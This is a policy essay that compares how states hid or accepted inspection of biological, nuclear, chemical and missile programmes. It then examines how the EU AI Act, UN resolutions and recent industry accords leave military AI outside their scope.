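Managers told scientists in the Soviet military institutes about the treaty but assured them that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had encouraged that belief. After it renounced biological weapons in 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that an American programme was secretly continuing. The operation ran until mid-1971. Leitenberg doubts that it influenced the Soviet decision, because none of the available Soviet documents mention it. But it illustrates how one agency's secret work can undermine a promise that the rest of its government means to keep.

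Outsiders suspected the Soviet biological weapons programme long before they could prove it existed. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet foreign ministry replied that the complaints were harming the Biological Weapons Convention and détente. Washington formally accused Moscow of a breach in January 1984. Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. CISSM's presentation concludes that a state can cheat successfully for 18 years on a treaty without verification. The cheating was successful in the sense that the work continued. The United States was suspicious for more than half that time but couldn't get the Soviet Union to change its behaviour.

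The Soviet biological weapons programme continued even after there was proof of it. American and British leaders and officials raised it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it, while Soviet military officials habitually lied to him about it. CISSM lists only four people who knew everything. When a Biopreparat official brought over a draft reply to the Western complaint, Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told him that "none of what is written here is true". Karpov's ministry then had to defend the reply abroad. Anyone who negotiates with foreign ministries over military AI should expect to meet officials who have to defend statements they know are false.

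The prospect of inspections did have some effect. In November 1986, the Politburo discussed destroying the biological weapons stockpiles and the machinery for filling weapons, because talks on a chemical weapons treaty were likely to lead to on-site visits. It set a deadline of 18 months, which the military and Biopreparat got extended into 1990. The threat of visits thus put pressure on what an inspector would recognise as a weapon, but advanced laboratory research, which could pass for ordinary microbiology, continued throughout.

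In 1992, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed, and Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then insisted on visits to American military medical laboratories in return, and on settling every definition and procedure in advance. The talks ended in 1996 without the promised access. Outsiders did get into the civilian and agricultural sites through Western-funded conversion projects, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to them when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

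The U.S. State Department (2025) asserts that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and is renovating one of the three laboratories. Russia denies having such a programme, and the public version of the American assessment contains too little evidence for a reader to judge who is right. The convention provides no way to check either. The United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001, and compliance and verification were still on the negotiating agenda in August 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Members exchange annual declarations, but only a little over 110 of 186 sent one in 2024. Russia files regularly and reports "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research.

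### Inspectors in the wrong buildings

Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. Such checks, which the agency calls safeguards, could show whether Iraq was diverting declared material, but they were poorly suited to finding material or plants that it had never declared.

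After Israel bombed a reactor at Iraq's Tuwaitha site in 1981, Iraq began a secret project to enrich uranium and did some of the work in other buildings there. The project mainly used huge electromagnets to separate the uranium. The United States had used this method for its first bombs and then abandoned it as wasteful, so foreign analysts were not looking for it.

The project was exposed after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers and an Iraqi defector helped them understand what to look for. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying away the magnet equipment. In September, Iraqi forces held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors had found documents from the weapons programme. Iraq might have kept the project secret for several more years if it had not invaded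 Kuwait.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work, though the host can ask for managed access. The protocol aims to establish that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into the same two parts.

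More than 140 states have accepted intrusive inspections by bringing the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol into force. However, the protocol is voluntary, and most of these states have no nuclear weapons programme to hide. Iran, one of the more important cases, stopped applying it in 2021.

Once Iraq's years of concealment had been exposed, its denials were hard to believe. By 2003 it no longer had a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States invaded partly because it wrongly believed that Iraq was hiding weapons. A state caught hiding one AI programme could also struggle to prove that it has no others.

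### Gaps that the treaties allow

Armed forces can also keep activities hidden without breaking any rule. The standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons lets a government withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid, which in practice means fuel for submarine reactors. The provision exists because some governments wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships.

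A government that withdraws nuclear material from safeguards to fuel a naval vessel must agree on an arrangement with the IAEA and keep it informed of the total quantity withdrawn. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency can't demand classified details about the vessel. Some naval reactors use uranium enriched enough for a bomb, so a state could hold weapons-grade material for years without any inspector seeing it.

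No state has used this provision yet. Canada planned nuclear submarines in the 1980s but cancelled them. Brazil is developing its own, Australia intends to get them from the United States and Britain, and both have opened talks with the agency about terms. Their agreements will be the first real test of whether a strict inspection system can include a military exemption and still work. The provision has one merit as a model for AI, which is that inspectors know how much material has been exempted. Exempting a stated number of chips would be less damaging than exempting anything a government calls military.

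Climate treaties had much lower military stakes. When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, the US delegation, under pressure from the Pentagon, sought protection for military operations. The resulting rules excluded emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping, whether civilian or military, from the national totals that the protocol limited. They also excluded emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Emissions from military fuel burned at home still counted. The United States never ratified the protocol.

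The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not exempt armed forces, but it does not require governments to report a separate total for military emissions either. The reporting guidelines include a category for military fuel, but governments can mark the figure confidential or merge it with other fuel use, and some do. Before the Paris rules took effect, China, India and Saudi Arabia, which have large military budgets, did not have to file the detailed annual inventories that richer countries produced.

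*Under the Radar* (2021), by two British research groups, the Conflict and Environment Observatory and Scientists for Global Responsibility, shows how incomplete the figures for reported military emissions are. Armed forces in the European Union reported about 4.5 million tonnes of emissions for 2018, but the two groups estimated the military sector's full carbon footprint in 2019 at 24.8 million tonnes. Concealment does not explain the whole gap, because the larger figure includes weapons factories and other suppliers, whose emissions governments record under industry. *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Parkinson and Cottrell, 2022) puts the worldwide footprint of armed forces and their suppliers at about 5.5 per cent of all emissions, an estimate that had to be extrapolated from the few countries with usable data.

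Fuel figures can reveal how much an air force flies, so governments have some security reason to withhold them. But a rival would learn little from an annual total, and several governments publish one without obvious harm. Inconvenience and habit are probably part of the reason others do not.

### Why generals accepted missile inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the strongest evidence that armed forces can accept foreign inspectors. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research centre. Americans carried out 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams at their own sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side also kept monitors at one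 of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

The Soviet military supported the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty because it removed American missiles that could hit the Soviet Union within minutes. But many officers resented Gorbachev's decision to give up 239 new shorter-range Oka missiles to get a deal. By the Soviet account, the Oka had a range of only 400 kilometres and so should have fallen outside the ban. In Washington, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to keep some missiles of the banned class with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him. Both armed forces got something they valued from the treaty, but political leaders had to impose its other terms.

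Gorbachev was also in charge of the biological programme, so the two cases involve the same leader and the same defence ministry in the same years. Yet the Soviet Union gave up the missiles and kept the laboratories. Under the missile treaty, it got enemy weapons removed in return. Closing the laboratories would have gained it nothing, because the United States had already renounced biological weapons and the Soviet Union had already promised to do the same. Missiles were also fairly hard to hide, and the Politburo openly debated them. Far fewer people knew about the biological programme, and hardly anyone else was in a position to argue for closing it. These explanations fit the facts, but a single comparison can't show which mattered most.

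In March 1987, the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place" under a planned missile treaty, and to its surprise the Soviets accepted. In August it cut back its demands. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, some US officials said the change removed provisions that Moscow could have used to spy on Western sites unrelated to the treaty, although the State Department denied that it had softened its position. Demanding sweeping access is easy when a rival is sure to refuse, and governments that call for intrusive monitoring of military AI may likewise find it less attractive once a rival agrees.

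Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defended the final terms in a speech included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze conceded that the Soviets could hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, might rule that out, and the United States didn't want to let Soviet inspectors do the same on its territory. But he argued that the Soviets couldn't test hidden missiles, train crews to use them or maintain their bases without the Americans noticing, and that the missiles would have little military value without those activities. Verification therefore had to detect militarily significant cheating in time for the United States to respond, but it didn't have to detect every violation.

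A newspaper cutting in the same file, however, cites unnamed sources who reported a quarrel in the Pentagon over how many SS-20 missiles the Soviets had. It says some officials believed the treaty left room for a large covert force, and that Weinberger's successor had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower the agency's estimate. So even for missiles, the standard example of something easy to count, one side had to take the starting number partly on trust.

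The strategic arms treaties, START I of 1991 and New START of 2010, were harder to verify because they set limits instead of a ban. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. In one type of inspection, inspectors picked a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number remained evident, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. This is managed access at its simplest, and it worked because the two sides had agreed to check only the number of warheads. They carried out 328 inspections under New START.

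Russia stopped accepting inspections under New START years before the treaty expired, but its officials kept saying it would observe the treaty's limits. Russia and the United States paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia exempted all its sites from inspection in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, citing the West's aims in Ukraine among other reasons. Russian officials said they would still observe the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records that they said so again on 11 February 2026, six days after the treaty expired, on condition that the United States did the same.

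The INF Treaty failed in a different way, years after its inspections ended. The text provided for them to stop in 2001, on the assumption that their work was done. By American accounts, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, around 2008. The Obama administration raised the matter from 2013 but made little progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). By 2018, press reports said that Russia was deploying the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American intelligence agencies had detected the missile without inspectors, but this did not lead Russia to give it up.

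### An inspection right that nobody has used

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 promised to destroy all their chemical weapons and accept regular inspections of declared sites. The convention also has the most ambitious inspection clause of any arms control treaty, which lets any member ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to launch a "challenge" inspection of another member. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls this right a key element of the convention. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that these inspections can cover any facility, at short notice and with no right of refusal, and that no state has ever requested one.

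Armed forces had good reasons to accept challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many no longer considered chemical weapons very useful, and the US Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stock in 1985. The convention also protects the host country. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote, the host has up to 108 hours before it must let inspectors inside the perimeter, and managed access allows it to cover equipment and remove sensitive papers. A 1998 US law goes further and lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. A military can evidently agree to inspection "anywhere" and rely on domestic law to keep inspectors out of its most sensitive sites.

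No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has used its right to request a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it knows where to look, and the host has several days to clean up. If the inspectors find nothing, the host can claim innocence and answer with a request of its own. Governments have instead created other procedures as needed, mostly because of Syria, where chemical attacks continued after it joined the convention in 2013. Investigators concluded in 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to hold Syrian government forces responsible for attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

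The convention has still led its members to destroy all the chemical weapons they declared, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, though this doesn't account for any weapons they did not declare. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged governments to set a precedent by holding the first challenge inspection. Stricker (2026), of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wants inspections at suspect Russian sites and the loss of Russia's voting rights if it refuses. Nobody knows whether the right to request these inspections has deterred cheating, since it has never been used. An AI treaty could include a similar clause, and armed forces might accept it fairly easily if they expected it to stay unused.

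### Does AI look more like missiles or microbes?

Scher considers data centres and chips the only inputs to AI research with a notable footprint. A large data centre is more like the Soviet biological plant at Stepnogorsk than a missile silo, because its size does not prove what it is for. The plant had 20,000-litre fermenters, and their size did not prove their purpose either.

The monitors at the Votkinsk missile factory had an easier job than monitors at a data centre would, because they could watch the gate for objects the size of a missile. A finished AI model can leave through a cable, so monitors would have to examine the computing itself to learn anything similar, and could no longer rely on counting objects.

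Nitze's argument about hidden missiles is also much weaker when applied to AI software. An army can test targeting software indoors on recorded images and train operators on simulators, without launches that a satellite could detect. A hidden model could therefore become militarily useful without the visible activity that would have revealed a hidden missile. The argument applies better to AI built into large weapons, such as uncrewed ships, which crews have to test at sea.

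Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of those advances with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100 chips, an amount Scher calls effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert project to build the most capable models would eventually need a large cluster. A ban on large training runs might therefore work as the threat of visits did on the Politburo in 1986, by putting pressure on the visible part of a programme while the research continued.

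Defectors helped expose the two big cases of cheating. Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet programme after satellites and intercepts had proved inconclusive, and another defector helped the inspectors in Iraq. Scher therefore lists whistleblowers first among ways to find covert AI projects, and suggests offering them large rewards and asylum for their families. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so there are many potential whistleblowers. But only 30 people at Vector knew the full story, and as AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who could reveal it.

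The 10 and 18 years in the table probably understate how long a well-run covert programme can last, because they cover only programmes that were exposed. A defector revealed the Soviet programme, and Iraq's came to light after it lost a war. South Africa's president announced in 1993 that the country had built and dismantled nuclear bombs. The table would not include a programme whose staff stayed loyal and whose government was never defeated and never confessed. The US State Department believes that China had an offensive biological programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China denies that it ever had one, and has not mentioned one in the declarations it has filed every year since 1989. If the State Department is right, China has kept the secret for about seventy years, with no admission or inspection to confirm it.

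The record also underrepresents armed forces that simply complied. Historians rarely write about laboratories that closed on schedule, and false suspicions usually fade without an invasion that proves them wrong. The record omits treaties that were never made because a general staff objected, too, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often armed forces cheat.

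## How AI laws and agreements leave the military out

Armed forces have no reason to oppose an AI treaty, or to cheat on it, if it already excludes their work. The Kyoto negotiators exempted some military fuel. AI rules have excluded military work more broadly, often in a single sentence near the start. The exclusion may cover a product, a use or a whole subject of discussion.

### Europe's two clauses

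The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes binding duties on companies that supply AI in Europe, wherever they are based. *Article 2* exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, including other parts of Article 2, but left this wording unchanged.

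The Act's military exclusion is wide despite the word "exclusively", because it applies "where and in so far" as a use is military, whatever the product was designed for. Recital 24 of the Council of the European Union's text, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, covers mixed cases. A company that sells one system for both civilian and military work must make it comply with the Act, but an army's use of that system for military purposes is still excluded. The Act also doesn't apply to an army's military use of a purely civilian product, even if the army hasn't modified it.

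A military system comes under the Act if the police borrow it or soldiers use it for humanitarian work, even temporarily, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies. This would be hard to enforce, since a regulator would have to learn that a classified system exists and that it was being used in this way.

The drafters also left a gap in the military exclusion, perhaps by accident. It mentions only "AI systems", while two research exclusions in the same article mention "AI systems or AI models". The difference matters because the Act regulates systems and models separately. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg et al., 2024) explains that a model is the trained component, and that it becomes a system when a developer adds what a user needs, such as an interface. A developer's duties for a general-purpose model begin when the developer first puts it on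 the European market, whether online, as a download or as a physical copy.

Read literally, the Act's duties for models would still apply to a company that sold a general-purpose model only to defence ministries. The company's lawyers would answer that the Act also leaves national security powers with the member states, and that the reasons for exempting systems apply just as well to models, and they might well win. A ministry that trained its own model and never supplied it to anyone else would have an easier case, because it would not have put anything on the market.

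The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely and treats national security a little more strictly. States need not apply the convention to work that protects their national security, but the text restates their other obligations on human rights and democracy. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou calls this security exception particularly hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. A state that uses an AI system to violate rights protected by the European Convention therefore remains liable under it, even where the AI convention does not apply.

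### Three drafts and a resolution

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel's 40 experts are to write an annual report. The Global Dialogue brings governments and others together for up to two days a year. Successive drafts in mid-2025 had ruled out using either body for outside scrutiny of military AI.

The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* mentioned the military only in describing the Global Digital Compact, which governments agreed in 2024, as containing commitments "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". This was background on the panel's origins and did not settle what the panel could study, so an expert who wanted to write about targeting software could have argued that nothing in the draft forbade it.

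The United Nations' third draft, of 24 June, applied the limit to the resolution itself, which now "focuses on artificial intelligence in the non-military domain" and "does not touch" military development or use. A body created by the resolution could still have taken up the subject. The fourth draft, of 17 July, prevented this by extending the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, and replaced "focuses on" with "limited to". It also specified that those activities "do not refer to" AI for military purposes, which, taken literally, would stop the panel from mentioning the subject.

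The UN General Assembly adopted the final version, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), as resolution 79/325 on 26 August. It keeps the fourth draft's limit almost word for word: the resolution and both bodies "are limited to the non‑military domain".

The drafts do not record which governments asked for these changes, so they can't show whether defence ministries pushed for them. Governments also scaled back the civilian provisions. The third draft provided for consultations on a further General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which became a declaration in the fourth draft. In the final text, the dialogue's co-chairs only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". The military limit may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to give the UN much of a role in AI.

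The limit also carries less weight because it appears in the preamble. Under the operative paragraph, which doesn't mention the military, the panel is to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and may write thematic briefs as it sees fit. The panel could surely study how well commercial models find flaws in software, even though armies want to know this too. It would find it much harder to defend a study of how an army uses those models.

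Even the UN's publicity is inconsistent on this point. *The artificial intelligence we want*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), describes the panel as an early warning system against threats that include AI in autonomous weapons. The resolution is a better guide to what the panel may do. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which begins in 2027.

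### Separate meetings for military AI

The UN discusses military AI in separate meetings, where civilian AI is excluded instead. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the General Assembly first worked on the subject in 2024, after passing several resolutions on peaceful uses. That December it adopted resolution 79/239, also titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). The resolution covers the whole life of a military system, from "pre-design" to decommissioning, but "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

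Resolution 80/58 of December 2025 continued the work on the military domain, despite opposition from the United States and Russia (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). According to the UN disarmament office (UNODA), the resolution set up a three-day informal meeting of states in Geneva, after which the office would produce a factual summary.

The UN's scientific panel excludes military AI and its disarmament meetings exclude civilian AI, so in principle the two together cover everything. This division works badly for a general-purpose model, which a company develops as a civilian product and an army may later adopt. The panel can examine the model's training but not its military use, while the disarmament meetings can discuss its military use, and even its procurement, but not the company's original training run.

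International talks on military AI are themselves split. In resolution 79/239, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on areas "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", because a separate group of government experts already handles those weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, regard the spread of AI discussions across so many forums in 2025 as a sign that governments see AI as a many-sided problem. That is fair, but a small country with few diplomats may struggle to follow all the forums, while a large one can choose which to cooperate in.

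### Promises that don't mention the military

The newest commitments come from companies as well as governments. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title doesn't limit the accord to a future kind of AI.

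*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord with four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones: internal controls, a company team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The controls are meant to cover a model's capabilities and its risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, during both training and deployment. Mascellino does not mention military customers or classified models.

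A company could take that silence to mean that the checks apply to every frontier model it trains, including one for the Pentagon, or it could decide that classified work falls under the customer's rules. No court is likely to settle which reading is right, because the accord creates no legal duties and Trump called it morally binding. Either way, the Department of Defense has promised nothing, because only companies signed alongside the president. The outside audits will be an early test of how companies read the accord. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the companies must hire auditors by 31 December. An auditor whose staff lack security clearances can't examine a classified model, even if the company wants it checked.

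Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). Any signatory could easily use "where appropriate" to leave out classified work. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the call could affect their armed forces only through the companies that supply them.

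National AI safety institutes have more direct access to the models. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* summarises a 2026 agreement under which the three companies let the US government test early versions of their models before public release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the tests. The tests take place before anyone adapts the model for a particular customer, so a flaw they find may well be present in a later military version too, but they can't reveal what an army adds afterwards.

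Outsiders can't check how far the American arrangements go, because the government's framework for testing civilian frontier models is confidential, much as a military one would be. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published in September by the American advocacy group ARI, asked the president to release it.

### Missing rules and secret rules

Other countries have similar exclusions, but nobody has a reliable count of the rules that apply to their armed forces instead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to count AI rules in general. It covers the EU and nineteen places that regulate general-purpose AI without having a developer of the most advanced models, among them Britain, France, India, Israel and South Korea. Five researchers read the laws, guidance and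 strategies in force or proposed by 30 July 2026, looking for risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents.

Even for civilian AI, only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law, although sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of these areas. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the official testing bodies lack the power to act on what they find, so an institute that gained access to a military model could probably do little more than report its findings.

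Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their study. They explain that exclusions like the EU's recur across their sample, and that militaries often do not publish their own rules, so a rule's absence from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

Their method for civilian AI would not work for a defence ministry. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every relevant official source and an outside expert could not name anything missing. A defence ministry's official sources are incomplete, and an expert who knows about a secret directive can't mention it. They did include defence as one of six factors in a score comparing the jurisdictions, which let them estimate a state's military weight but not the rules its military follows on AI.

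A blank entry for defence would be as ambiguous as a ministry's silence about its programmes, because an army with strict but secret rules for testing AI would look the same as an army with no rules. An exclusion clause lets both armies tell a foreign diplomat that the matter is outside the agreement.

### One model, from public release to a classified network

Suppose a company that signed the White House accord trains a general-purpose model and sells it in Europe, and a European army later obtains a copy. Something similar happened in the United States, where Scale AI built Defense Llama from a model that Meta had released to the public. The table shows how the wording of each text applies at each stage.

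| Stage | EU AI Act | White House accord | UN forum that can discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | Duties mostly haven't begun | Internal controls and audits apply | Scientific panel |
| It releases the model in Europe | Duties for models begin | Still applies | Scientific panel |
| A contractor builds one system on it for police and army | The contractor must comply, but the army's use is exempt | The contractor hasn't signed | Panel for the police, disarmament meetings for the army |
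| The contractor makes a version only for the army | That system is exempt | The contractor hasn't signed | Disarmament meetings |
| The army copies it to a classified network and retrains it | Exempt | The army hasn't signed | Disarmament meetings, in general terms |
| The army lends it to border police | Applies again | Neither has signed | Scientific panel |

At the fourth stage, the company is still responsible for the version it released to the public, but these texts no longer require anyone to test the altered version or to tell an outsider when it fails. Retraining on the classified network is the most worrying step because it can change how a model behaves, which makes the civilian tests of the original a poor guide. The company may not hear of a failure unless the army chooses to report it.

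Some law still applies to military AI. In resolution 79/239, the General Assembly affirmed that international humanitarian law and human rights law apply throughout the life of a military AI system. European data protection law may also apply. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU case law exempts national security work from it only where governments act alone, so it could still cover a contractor's system that uses records from internet providers. These laws restrict what an army or agency may do, but none requires anything like routine reporting on how the model performs.

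### The case for leaving armies out, and the reply

The EU gives its reasons for the exclusion in recital 24 of the AI Act. National security is the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaties, and defence policy is subject to public international law, which the EU calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI and lethal force. For national security, the EU also cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of those activities. The recital doesn't mention secrecy by name, but it is presumably a large part of those needs.

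The argument from sovereignty is strong. The EU doesn't command its members' armies, and an AI law that tried to regulate them would probably have met a legal challenge or never passed. A product safety law would also be an odd main standard for judging a targeting system, since the laws of war already require armies to tell soldiers from civilians.

The appeal to international law is less convincing, because governments have so far put very little about AI into it. Resolution 79/239 affirms that existing law applies and encourages states to hold exchanges and share good practice, but it does not require them to test models or report accidents. Governments that argue such duties belong in international law could add them, but the United States and Russia have opposed even the resolutions that continue the discussion.

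Critics in Europe have mostly objected that the clause's scope is vague. When the proposed exclusion was for "military purposes", the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether it would extend to peacekeeping, conflict prevention or helping other countries fight terrorism. The final law partly resolved this by bringing humanitarian uses back under the Act. But it also extended the exclusion to "national security", which member states don't define in a common way.

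Vogiatzoglou goes further, arguing that the clause contradicts the EU's own Court of Justice. In a 2020 case, *La Quadrature du Net*, the court held that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves, without involving private companies. The AI Act's exemption applies to everyone, including those companies. Governments had tried to get nearly the same wording into a privacy law in 2021, so the clause looks like a deliberate attempt to regain powers the court had limited. Vogiatzoglou and the civil society groups cited in the article fear that security agencies will stretch the exception to cover matters such as border control.

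Vogiatzoglou also doubts that many companies will use the exemption, since building a separate system only for security agencies may not be profitable. That may be true of office software, but it is less persuasive for targeting systems, which have no civilian buyers to lose. Recital 24 also allows an army to use a system that complies with the Act, so a company does not need two versions, as the article suggests it would.

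The best argument against a complete exclusion comes from the Act's treatment of the police. Police forces also have secrets, but the legislators kept them under the law and wrote exceptions to particular duties. They could have proposed something similar for some military uses, such as a duty to report serious accidents confidentially to a security-cleared national body. Member states might have refused that too, but if an army had rejected confidential reporting to its own government, the refusal would have revealed more about its attitude to outside scrutiny than the exclusion does.

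## Which governments have signed, voted for or refused military AI agreements

A government can't use an exclusion clause to keep military AI out of an agreement that is entirely about military AI. It has to sign, vote or refuse in public, and governments have had about a dozen occasions to do so since 2023. All these texts are easy to support because none requires inspection or obliges a state to declare a programme. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states refuse deals because inspectors would see too much, but that can't explain any refusal of these texts.

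UN votes in the table are in the order yes, no, abstain.

| Text | Date | Support | Who opposed it or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM "Call to Action" | February 2023 | More than 50 states, including the United States and China | Russia (not invited) |
| US-led Political Declaration | February 2023, revised that November | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action" | September 2024 | More than 60 states, including the United States | China, Russia |
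| REAIM "Pathways to Action" | February 2026 | 35 states at the summit, 45 on Spain's later list | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel |
| UN resolution on military AI | December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Russia and North Korea voted no |
| UN resolution on military AI | December 2025 | 167–5–5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted no |
| UN resolution on military AI, committee vote | October 2026 | 171 in favour | – |
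| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted no |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2025 | 164–6–7 | United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus, North Korea and Burundi voted no; China abstained |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, committee vote | Autumn 2026 | 163 in favour | – |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | 118–9–44 | No nuclear-armed state voted yes |
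| CCW mandate to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | Consensus of 128 parties | United States and Russia blocked a stronger mandate |

The UN votes twice on each disarmament resolution, in the First Committee in the autumn and in the full General Assembly some weeks later. Every member state sits on both, but attendance differs, so committee totals are comparable only with other committee totals. Even these are slightly uncertain. For the 2025 committee vote on military AI, Klare gives 166 in favour, while Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, give 163.

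### An American declaration and three summits

The US State Department announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. Endorsers promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, test systems for their intended uses, train operators, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version other governments endorsed in November 2023 did not. Endorsers met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups.

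The declaration's standing has been unclear since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That autumn, American diplomats told the First Committee that their country was the "gold standard" for military AI. The United States' *Explanation of vote* cites the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles as proof, but not the declaration, though this was a good opportunity to invoke it. A political declaration doesn't expire, so the 58 endorsements presumably stand, but it is unclear how much effort Washington still puts into it.

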